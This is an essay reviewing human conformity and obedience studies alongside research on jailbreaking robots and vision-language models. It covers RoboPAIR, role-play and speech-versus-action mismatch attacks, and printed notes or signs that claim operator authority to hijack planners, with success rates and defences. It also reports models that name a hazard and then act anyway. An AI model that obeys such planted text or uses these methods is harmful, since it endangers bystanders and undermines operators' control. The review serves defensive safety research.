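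Asch could also change the error rate without changing what anyone saw. One opponent had almost no effect (3.6 percent errors), but three raised the rate to 31.8 percent. A single partner who told the truth cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Even a partner whose answer was further from the truth than the majority's cut them to 9 percent. That partner gave no correct information about the lines, so better perception can't explain the improvement. Participants apparently needed someone else to break the unanimity before they would rely on what they saw.

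### When wording changes a memory

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer tested whether the wording of a question changes what people believe they saw. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), they showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed", "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour with "smashed" and about 32 with "contacted". In a second experiment, 150 students watched one accident and were asked a week later whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 whose question about speed used "smashed" said yes, compared with seven of the 50 whose question used "hit" and six of the 50 who were not asked about speed.

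The students had seen the accident, but one verb still affected their reports. By the time they heard the verb, though, the film was over and they could not look again. Critics also dispute whether questions like these alter the memory itself. In *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) showed people a hammer, for example, and later told them it had been a screwdriver. When the test offered a choice between a hammer and a wrench, the misled participants did as well as everyone else. The false detail seems to have filled a gap or competed with the original memory, which was often still there.

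Witnesses to real events may also be harder to mislead. Yuille and Cutshall (1986), in *A Case Study of Eyewitness Memory of a Crime*, interviewed 13 people four to five months after they saw a shooting, and two misleading questions had little effect. This fits the idea that physical involvement protects a memory, but a study of 13 witnesses to one memorable event can't establish it.

### When an order overrides distress

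In Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another man electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him in a few fixed phrases to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the highest voltage. Many sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their skin. Most carried on despite these strong bodily reactions, which is a problem for the argument that bodily stakes would give a machine a reason to resist manipulation.

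Milgram's later variations, collected in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), are better evidence that the senses matter. When the victim sat in the same room, 40 percent of participants went to the end, and when participants had to press the victim's hand onto the shock plate, 30 percent did. Seeing and touching the victim therefore roughly halved obedience. But obedience fell further, to about 21 percent, when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. When two experimenters in the room gave opposite orders, nobody went to the end. These participants no longer had a single authority to obey, but they had no better view of the victim than others had.

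The study has been heavily criticised. Lönnqvist reviews archival work showing that Milgram adjusted his procedure until compliance was high, and that his teaching film played down the participants who resisted. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real, and someone who thinks the victim is acting has less reason to stop. Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed in the shocks stopped earlier on average than those who had doubts. The headline figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone on command, but it is unlikely to be mostly an artefact. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) stopped the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point, 70 percent of participants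 were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's study.

### The case that people are hard to fool

Some cognitive scientists think people are less gullible than these experiments make them seem. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) argues that people must have evolved ways of filtering what they hear, because communication can last only if listeners gain from it on average, and they would not gain if they believed whatever speakers wanted them to believe. The paper distinguishes vigilance towards the *source*, which concerns whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, from vigilance towards the *content*, which concerns whether a claim fits what the listener already knows.

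*The Ontogenesis of Trust* (Clément, Koenig and Harris, 2004) found that most four-year-olds preferred to learn from someone who had been accurate before. But the children ignored even that person's testimony when it contradicted what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective.

Adults also resist group pressure better when what they see is clear and they care about being right. Franzen and Mader paid some participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and errors fell from 33 to 25 percent. They also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues (1996) in which 90 people answered eyewitness questions after hearing others answer wrongly. A chance to win $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, when the task was easy, but raised it when the task was hard. If that result is right (the sample was small), people who badly want a correct answer rely on their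 eyes when they can see well and on other people when they can't.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that propaganda and advertising mostly fail and that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. Experiments showing that a conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions are some evidence against this view.

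Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily manipulation, since the arguments may be good. But the listeners in these experiments, unlike the chatbots, had bodies, and a body is little help in judging a political argument.

### Eyes or knowledge of speakers?

People use both perception and social reasoning to guard against being misled. Perception gives them evidence about whether a claim is true, which is how the four-year-olds could overrule a trusted informant after looking for themselves. People use social reasoning to judge how much a speaker's word should count against that evidence, and Asch's participants had trouble with this. They could see the lines well but didn't know what to make of half a dozen apparently honest people who disagreed.

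One comparison suggests that good evidence alone gives limited protection. After the line task, Franzen and Mader asked the same participants political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. On that question, 72 percent of participants said yes when the group said yes, compared with 29 percent when the group said no. Across five such questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points, close to the 33 percent error rate on the lines, even though participants could check only the lines by looking. Franzen and Mader acknowledge that participants may have held their political opinions weakly, so this comparison is only suggestive.

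Source vigilance requires knowing people's records, interests and roles. People learn some of this from faces and voices, but much of it through language. These concepts are also, like Dove's example of "justice", among the least bodily that people have. Arbib and Cuccio (2026), in *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, say that the roles and procedures of a bureaucracy make no sense outside a culture, although people describe them in bodily terms such as "at the top". Being entitled to give a robot orders is a role of this kind.

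### How far the comparison with machines goes

These psychologists varied the pressure on their participants, but all of the participants were grounded, as everyone is. Their results show that grounding doesn't make a listener immune to manipulation, but they can't rule out that it gives some protection. A person with no experience of lines or pain might have done worse.

People also often failed because of motives that a robot may not share. Asch's participants were embarrassed to disagree with the group, and some wanted to please him. A robot has no reason to feel embarrassed, although developers train language models to be agreeable, which could have a similar effect. A leading question may also change a witness's report of an accident, but a robot can store and replay its camera footage, so the question need not change its record.

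In other respects the robot is more vulnerable than Milgram's participants. They knew who was giving the orders but gave him too much authority. A language model can also get the source wrong, by treating a note on the counter as an order from its operator. An attacker may also be able to test sentences on a copy of the robot until one works, whereas Milgram had only one try with each participant.

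## Does adding sight or a body make a model better at refusing?

Milgram's participants obeyed less often when they could see or touch the person they thought they were hurting. If machines behaved similarly, a model with a camera or a robot arm would refuse more harmful requests than the same model in a chat window. The best test would keep the model and the content of the request the same, and change only the request's form or what the model controls. A few experiments come close, some with pictures and some with robots.

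### The same request in words and in pictures

*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) found that LLaVA-1.5, a leading open VLM at the time, tended to refuse a harmful request when the accompanying picture was irrelevant and to comply when the picture matched the request.

The proposed explanation is that the language model typically learns to refuse harmful text requests before it learns to use images, and the captioned pictures used in the later training usually include no harmful requests or refusals. The model therefore learns what pictures show without learning that a picture can be a reason to refuse.

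Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used pictures to hide the harmful part of a request in a code made of symbols, in a scene where a harmless object stood in for a harmful one, behind a harmless word on something like a book cover, or in a riddle. They compared each attack with a text version of the same trick.

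The symbol code worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 for 41 percent of requests as a picture and 11 percent as text. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. Claude Haiku's result fits that conclusion, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally vulnerable to both versions of the code (15 percent), and the riddles worked better as text on every model that had results for both versions. Across all four attacks, the picture version worked better in 11 of the 23 comparisons. Some picture attacks failed because the model misread the picture, so they may work better on models with better vision.

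Azulay and colleagues also looked inside open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Earlier research had found that refusal in language models depends largely on activity along one direction in their internal vectors. This activity was much weaker when a harmless object replaced the harmful one in a picture. But words for the harmful object still ranked high in the middle of the network, which suggests that the model had represented what the scene implied. These findings are preliminary, but they show how a model could identify the harmful concept in a picture without that concept triggering a refusal.

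Sight does not have to weaken refusal. The picture attacks from *MM-SafetyBench* succeeded for 6 to 11 percent of requests on GPT-5.2, compared with 38 to 61 percent on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B. Both models accept images, so the difference must come from something else, such as their safety training. These results don't suggest that sight makes a model better at refusing. Sight gives attackers another way to make a request, and developers have to train the model to refuse requests made that way too.

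### The first systematic jailbreaks of robots

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches for requests that make a robot do something harmful. One language model writes a disguised request and sends it to the robot's model. A second scores how harmful the response is, and a third checks whether the robot could run the resulting commands. The first model uses the scores to improve its request, for up to ten rounds.

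They tested three systems, each with a different level of access for the attacker:

- **Dolphins**, a self-driving model that takes video and text. The attacker had full access, including the model's parameters.
- **The Clearpath Jackal**, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the planner's instructions and the system's design but could not alter the controller.
- **The Unitree Go2**, a commercial robot dog that apparently used GPT-3.5. The attacker could only give it voice commands.

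Robey and colleagues tested each system five times on each of seven harmful tasks, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit. They compared RoboPAIR with a plain request and three other attacks. One repeated a refused request without the harmful details, another put the request into a fixed template, and the third was PAIR, the chatbot attack that RoboPAIR is based on.

| Successful trials out of 35 | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
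|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeated request without the harmful details | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Success meant different things for different systems. An attack on Dolphins succeeded if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan, whereas the Go2 had to carry out the action. PAIR often produced talk instead of action, or called functions that the robot didn't have, so its low scores are not good evidence of resistance. A later section discusses how much protection physical limits give.

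The repeated request is the most informative row because the robot usually complied when the attacker asked for the movements alone, even though it had just refused the harmful version, which was still in its context window. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", even when people make little effort to deceive them. One reason is that the harm in a movement depends on the situation. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) points out that "move forward" is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff, so a filter that looks for harmful words would miss the danger.

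A robot's sensors could in principle supply the missing context, but in the Jackal's case they made the robot better at the task its attacker had chosen. The Jackal's planner had a partial map of its surroundings and could inspect what was there. Once jailbroken, the planner used this information to work out where the robot could do the most damage.

The RoboPAIR experiment shows that contact with the world did not protect these three systems. It doesn't show that a body makes a model *easier* to manipulate, because Robey and colleagues did not try the same requests on the same models running as chatbots, and the models were weak by current standards. The team told the manufacturers before publishing, according to Wojcik (2024), in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*.

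### When a robot refuses aloud and acts anyway

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who know nothing about a robot's model and can only talk to it. The team built a robot planner that could run on any of five models and wrote 277 harmful requests for physical actions. With the planner running on GPT-4-turbo, plain requests produced a harmful action 25 percent of the time.

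Existing chatbot jailbreaks lowered this rate to between 1 and 14 percent. The model often accepted the harmful request but stopped behaving like a robot, so it produced alarming text but no movement. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed three attacks for robots. Role-play that kept the model acting as a robot raised the rate to 83 percent, and describing a harmful act in innocent-sounding terms raised it to 65 percent.

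The remaining attack exploited mismatches between a robot's speech and its movements. In many such systems, the planner writes a structured reply with one field for speech and another for movement commands. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a model would sometimes put an apology and a refusal in the speech field but the harmful command in the movement field, so the robot would refuse aloud while its arm carried out the command. The attack pressed the model to fill in both fields and succeeded 66 percent of the time.

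In these systems, the same model writes both the refusal and the command as text, and nothing in the design makes them agree. An operator who hears a refusal therefore can't assume that the arm will stay still. This counts against the claim that a robot's words are tied to its acts, because if they were, a robot that said "I can't do that" would stay still.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the model lacks "true embodiment" and does not understand its own body. The second is that safety training contains plenty of conversation and little code, so the model has learned to refuse in sentences but not in commands. The second is simpler and resembles the explanation for pictures. A defender of grounding would prefer the first, since it implies that a properly grounded robot would not have this problem.

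One of their defences was a version of LLaVA-1.5 with extra training on experience from a virtual environment. The success rate of attacks that described harmful acts in innocent-sounding terms fell from 60 to 49 percent, which fits the earlier prediction that grounding helps a system recognise an act under a different name. But the success rate rose from 36 to 38 percent for attacks that exploit mismatches between what the model says and what it does, and from 40 to 46 percent for role-play. A separate check that compared the robot's speech with its commands cut the success rate of the mismatch attacks from 36 to 21 percent. The embodied training did not make the model's actions match its words more reliably, though this was a single small model and some of the differences are slight.

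When Zhang and colleagues used a real robot arm with GPT-4-turbo, their attacks succeeded in 69 percent of trials, compared with 23 percent for plain requests. Success also depended heavily on the model. In tests without a real arm, role-play succeeded 45 percent of the time on GPT-4o, about half its rate on GPT-4-turbo, although the planner's design was the same. A success rate from 2024 therefore partly reflects how well a 2024 model resisted jailbreaks in general, and it is weak evidence of how a newer model would respond.

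### Google DeepMind's tests of its robot models

Google DeepMind has published several safety tests for robots under the name ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, which tests whether models understand physical safety in realistic situations, some of them taken from hospital injury reports.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, and Gemini Robotics-ER ("embodied reasoning"), which was trained for robotics, did similarly well at judging whether situations were safe. The robotics training did not damage the model's judgement, but it gave no clear advantage either, even though it included questions of this kind.

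ASIMOV-2.0 added videos and rules specific to a robot's body, such as limits on force. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports a gap between models' performance on text and on other kinds of input. *ARC* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke more than 30 percent of the constraints when they had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and an image together. Several newer generations have since replaced these 2025 models.

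In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planner beats its predecessor and other frontier models at following physical safety rules and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), reports that the planner does about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash at refusing to produce harmful content. In the card, Google DeepMind also tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work.

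So the robotics training seems to have improved physical caution and left refusal of harmful content about where it was. Neither result is much evidence about manipulation, because nobody in these tests tries to talk the robot out of its rules. A robot that stops when a person approaches may or may not still stop after someone tells it to ignore that rule. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe calls to the model that moves the robot, and whether it asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This comes closer to testing what a model is willing to do, but it still doesn't test the planner against an attacker.

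### The same model in chat and in control of a robot

A model can judge correctly that an act is unsafe and do it anyway. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested this with seven models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a power bank in water. They kept the models and tasks fixed and varied the interface:

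| Interface in the text and simulation tests | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| A user asks for instructions in text | 73% |
| A text prompt puts the model in charge of a robot and asks for its plan | 84% |
| The model writes code for the robot, without images | 25% |
| The model sees camera images and moves the grippers | 19% |

Most of the drop in refusals happened before the models received any images. Telling a model in text that it controlled a robot did not reduce refusals, and showing it the scene did not restore them. Refusals fell sharply when the model had to produce commands instead of sentences. *BadRobot* had found a gap at the same point two years earlier. On a physical robot with the same kind of gripper control, the models refused in 18 percent of 612 trials.

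Missing information doesn't explain the drop. In another condition, Sun and colleagues gave the models controlling the grippers a list naming every object, and these models never refused the power bank task. Models that had the same list but only had to write a plan refused it in 68 of 70 samples.

Seeing the scene did seem to help in one task, in which Sun and colleagues asked the models to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll. Both Claude models agreed to every such text request from a user, but on the physical robot the six models tested there refused 70 of 118 doll trials, more than for any other task. Of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved, about half mentioned that the doll might be a real infant. That is a sensible reason to stop, but someone might remove it by assuring the robot that the object was only a doll.

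*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) divides the path from chat to robot into six steps. Each of its 11 tasks pairs an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, the robot has to put anything that needs to be kept cold into a laboratory fridge, but the fridge is for reagents and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. Every setting gives the model the information that reveals the hazard. Across six models, unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent when the models controlled a simulated arm. Replacing a written description with an image added 11 percentage points and was the only single step with a statistically clear effect.

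But the models varied widely around that average. The three open-weight models became much less safe, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash going from 2 percent unsafe actions to 80. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no measurable increase in unsafe actions, so a robot interface does not have to weaken a model's refusals. The safest models also refused some harmless tasks, so part of their safety may be general caution.

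Alt also tested persistence, which is closer to manipulation. When a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times with reassurance, a claim of authority and a complaint about the consequences of refusing. None of this added information about the hazard. The models gave way about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. In 73 percent of the unsafe episodes in SayDo, the model correctly pointed out the hazard and then acted anyway. Milgram's experimenter also used fixed phrases to press his participants, who could likewise see that something was wrong.

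### The body, the model or the software in between?

Sun and colleagues found that every model they tested refused less when it controlled a robot, while Alt found no such decline in the closed models. Both experiments included GPT-6 Astra, so the age or weakness of the model can't explain the disagreement.

The software that connects the model to the robot, called a *harness*, may explain part of it. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a cheap robot arm and three harmful household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The harness repeatedly prompted the model for the next movement towards the user's goal. The model could give up, but the harness described this option as being for unachievable goals. GPT-6 Astra refused in none of the 15 trials and completed the harmful task in four. It failed in the other 11 because it couldn't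 manage the movements.

Grover then showed the model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. The model evidently had the necessary knowledge but rarely used it while moving the arm. The harm came up three times in its logged reasoning and notes across 464 calls. Grover tested only one version of the harness, so the experiment can't show which feature was responsible. Asking the model whether it would carry out an instruction also calls for a safety judgement, while asking for the next movement does not.

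In Alt's tests, by contrast, one of the robot's commands let the model speak to the operator, and the model could stop at any point. That might have made refusing easier, though nobody has tested this directly.

Two other experiments with GPT-6 Astra show how much its behaviour varies. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had it control a robot arm as a coding agent, a program that writes and runs its own code. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, ranging from harmful orders to ordinary jobs with a hazard along the way.

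| Experiment | What GPT-6 Astra controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | An arm, by setting joint positions | Refused none of 15 harmful tasks |
| Sun and Zhang | An arm, by writing code | Refused none of 36 tasks; 72 to 94% ended in harm |
| Alt | An arm, through ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" | Unsafe in at most 10% of episodes |
| Zhu and colleagues | An arm, through single movements and longer skills | Harm in 11% of simulated runs and 2 of 13 physical runs |

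The tasks differ, so the rows don't measure exactly the same thing. But every row tests the same model with a camera and an arm, so having a body can't by itself explain why the model refuses in some tests and complies in others.

These figures also mix willingness with skill. Sun and Zhang found that harmful outcomes rose from 72 to 94 percent when they let GPT-6 Astra reason for longer. The model refused nothing at either setting, so it seems only to have become better at carrying out the tasks. Clumsiness can make a model look safer than it is, as Grover's failed trials show, but it can also cause harm, and Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the harm from Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna to unstable movement. To measure willingness, experimenters have to count refusals separately from failed attempts.

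RoboPAIR and *BadRobot* used models from 2024 or earlier, and better models resist some attacks better. But the newest results show that a strong model can refuse in chat yet comply when controlling a robot, even without a jailbreak. None of these 2026 robot experiments repeats RoboPAIR's search for disguised requests on current models, so it is less clear how well the newest robots would resist a determined attacker, though an attacker would hardly need a disguise where a plain order already works.

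Zhu and colleagues reduced harm without changing the model or the body. They gave the planner a written safety policy and added a separate model that uses the camera images to approve or reject the task, each action and certain irreversible steps. Harm from GPT-6 Astra in simulation fell from 11 percent to zero, and it safely completed slightly more tasks. The reviewing model needs the images to judge what an action would do, but they help because the system checks them for safety at the right moments.

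Zhu and colleagues also found some evidence that the presence of real people makes models more cautious. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined to work near a person. On the physical robot, these two models and two others never managed to move a cleaver safely around someone's hand or to hand someone a small knife, and in many trials they didn't start the movement. This resembles Milgram's finding about proximity, but the tasks here were legitimate. If the kitchen robot behaved this way, it would keep its hot pan away from the guest, but it would also be unable to pass the cook a knife.

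## Can text in the surroundings take over a robot's task?

In the robot experiments described so far, the person giving the harmful order could address the robot directly. Someone passing through the kitchen may not be able to give the robot orders, but can still leave a note on the counter. Such a note is an indirect prompt injection and mainly targets authority.

Many experiments on attacks through text in a robot's surroundings use harmless orders, such as putting a banana in the wrong basket. Safety training gives a model no reason to refuse such an order, so its response depends mainly on how much authority it gives the text.

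### How a sign becomes an instruction

Suppose the operator tells the kitchen robot to take the pan to the sink, while a note on the counter orders it to give the pan to whoever stands nearest. If the robot uses a VLM as its planner, the note can affect the arm in five steps:

1. **Camera.** The robot photographs the counter to find the pan, and the note beside the pan appears in the same picture.
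2. **Reading.** The image encoder processes the letters along with the rest of the picture, so the model can read the note without any extra software. Some robots instead use optical character recognition (OCR), a program that transcribes the text in a picture.
3. **Shared context.** The encoded picture or the transcript joins the operator's order in the model's context window.
4. **Plan.** The model predicts the robot's next step from everything in the window. If the note outweighs the order, that step is to hand over the pan.
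5. **Movement.** The controller carries out the step as it would any other.

The attack can fail at the reading step, if the model overlooks or misreads the note, or at the planning step, if the model reads the note but still follows the operator's order. Better vision makes reading failures rarer, which helps the attacker.

Written words could mislead vision models before anyone used such models to plan for robots. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that text laid over an image could change how CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, classified the image. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The text could make CLIP misclassify an object but couldn't give it a new task, because CLIP only compares pictures with text. A vision-language model (VLM) that plans for a robot can follow instructions, so words in a picture can change its task too.

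### Notes on a sorting table

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) reported a detailed test of such notes. Three baskets stood on a table under a camera. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. A VLM received a photograph of the table and an order to place a fruit. It had to name an item, a basket and the steps for a robot arm, then briefly explain its decision.

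A printed note lay below the baskets in every photograph. The team wrote 20 hostile notes and, as a control, one friendly greeting. They tested each note ten times with every combination of three table arrangements, three wordings of the order and three models, for 5,670 trials. An attack counted as successful if the model's choice of item and basket matched what the note was meant to achieve.

The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent on Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never produced a wrong placement of the kind the attacker wanted, so the mere presence of writing doesn't explain the result. The content of the note mattered a great deal, as the averages over the three wordings of the order show:

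| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain label, such as a sign for a drop-off point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Direct contradiction of the order | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| Order in the name of the operator, the system or a safety rule | 72% | 70% | 11% |

Plain labels failed to take over the robot's task in all 1,350 trials, so the models did not act on all the text they could read. However, some of the labels may have failed because they didn't clearly point to a particular basket.

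Notes that invoked an authority worked best. One note, written as an override from the operator, succeeded 80 percent of the time on average across the three models. For that average, Qwen must have followed it in at least 40 percent of trials, even if GPT-4o and Gemini followed it every time. The only evidence that the operator had written the note was its wording. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighed the label in text.

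A more detailed order from the real operator did not protect the robot. The first wording named only the basket, the second named a banana and the basket, and the third stated the whole sorting rule. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 21.3, 25.7 and 41.2 percent of the time, respectively. The rates were 19.2, 30.0 and 31.8 percent on GPT-4o, and 5.2, 2.8 and 7.0 percent on Qwen.

Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule lets a hostile note replace it with another. Notes with a new sorting rule never worked when the operator had simply named a basket. When the operator had stated a rule, they worked in 38 percent of trials on Gemini, 20 percent on GPT-4o and 6 percent on Qwen. This difference accounts for about 10 of the 15 percentage points by which Gemini's overall rate rose between the second and third wordings. The third wording also required more reasoning, because the model had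 to apply a general rule instead of following a direct order about one fruit, and this may have made other notes more persuasive too.

### Reading the note and obeying it

Almost every successful attack (99.9 percent) left a trace in the model's explanation, which mentioned the note. This makes it possible to split the attack success rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{mention}).$$

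The first part is the share of trials in which the model mentions the note. The second is the share of those trials in which it also does what the attacker wanted. A complete formula would add the trials in which the attack succeeded without the model mentioning the note, but there were hardly any.

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies once it mentions it | Product | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
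| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 0.29 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05 | 5.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini had similar success rates for different reasons. Gemini mentioned the note more often but was also more likely to reject it, sometimes explaining that the operator's order took precedence. GPT-4o seldom mentioned the note but usually complied when it did.

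Qwen's success rate was less than a fifth of GPT-4o's. Qwen mentioned the note about two thirds as often as GPT-4o did, and when it mentioned the note, it complied about a quarter as often, so most of the difference came from compliance.

Better perception could make a robot easier to hijack. By the same calculation, if GPT-4o had mentioned notes as often as Gemini did and its compliance rate had stayed the same, attacks on it would have succeeded about 40 percent of the time (0.521 × 0.767).

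But a model can notice a note without mentioning it. The models wrote their explanations after naming the item and basket. A model that follows the operator's order can leave the note out of its explanation, while one that departs from the order has to give some reason. GPT-4o may therefore have read many notes and dismissed them without mentioning them. In that case, the table understates how often GPT-4o read the notes and overstates how often it obeyed the ones it read. The product of the two rates would still match the measured success rate, because it does so almost by definition.

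### Ignoring, checking or erasing the note

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences on the same table:

| Attack success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Asking the model in a separate call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking all text in the picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

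The instruction to ignore text worked almost perfectly on Gemini but less well on GPT-4o. When the operator's order stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two notes every time, one reporting that the blue basket was out of service and one prohibiting its use. The false report targets what the model believes as well as whose instructions it follows, since a robot should change its plan if a basket really is out of service.

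In the second defence, the model received the picture, the operator's order and the proposed plan, and judged whether the plan followed the order. The picture still contained the note, so the attacker could also influence the check. The remaining failures on Gemini came mostly from notes about safety or calibration. On GPT-4o they came mostly from notes that invoked an authority when the operator had stated the sorting rule.

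Masking used OCR to find text and covered it with a plain colour before the model saw the image. No attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. The robot also lost the ability to read, but sorting toy fruit requires no reading. A kitchen robot that masked all text might be unable to tell salt from sugar, and Samarakoon and colleagues warn of similar problems with warehouse shelves, food packaging and medicine labels.

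The experiment used still photographs, and no robot arm carried out the plans. The models date from 2024 and 2025, several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so these success rates may not apply to newer robots. People also wrote the notes by hand, and an attacker who could test many versions might do better.

### Signs that steer drones and cars

In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), the attacker's program used a language model to propose short phrases, tried them on the target model, and then searched for the most effective combination of phrase and colours. The attacker could not see inside the target model but knew its task and written instructions, and could query it beforehand. A passer-by would usually know less.

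The researchers tested GPT-4o and the smaller open-weight model InternVL2.5 on three jobs. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a car had to decide how to drive, and another drone had to find a particular police car. The table gives results on images not used to design the signs. The columns for images without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway.

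| Job | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The highest rate in the study was 93 percent. InternVL looks more resistant, but it also made more mistakes when no sign was present. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better reading ability, which fits the idea that better perception can help an attacker.

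Two of these signs made false statements about the scene, which the next section covers, rather than claiming the authority to give orders. In the police search, the sign put the police department's name on a civilian car. In another flight simulation, the sign marked a debris-covered roof as safe, and the drone landed there in 92 percent of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof. The driving signs were closer to orders because they told the car to go ahead or turn.

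The team also tested printed signs with a small robot car. Another vehicle blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers photographed the scene under different lighting and from different positions. GPT-4o wrongly issued a command to proceed in 4 percent of cases without a sign, 88 percent with a sign on the other vehicle and 93 percent with a sign at the side. For InternVL, the figures were 17, 54 and 42 percent.

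GPT-4o's explanations show that it had identified the danger. In one example, it described the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign to mean that going ahead was safe. It had enough visual evidence to reject the order, but it gave more weight to the sign.

The colours of a sign also mattered. The landing attack on GPT-4o succeeded 26 percent of the time when the program chose only the words and the colours were plain, and 73 percent of the time when it chose the colours too. People also use colour to recognise official signs, but anyone with a printer can copy it. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* that the researchers do not understand why such details matter. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English,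 so a robot might follow a sign that bystanders do not understand.

### When the sign orders something harmful

A sign can also tell a robot to do something its safety training should make it refuse. This tests both whether the robot takes orders from signs and whether it will carry out a harmful one. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, built a benchmark of 3,957 harmful orders for household robots, including to injure living things, destroy objects and invade people's privacy. They pasted short texts into pictures of simulated rooms and had six VLMs plan the robot's actions. GPT-4o judged whether each plan was harmful. Attack success ranged from 21 percent on Claude 3.5 to 75 percent on Qwen3-VL, with GPT-4o at 59 percent.

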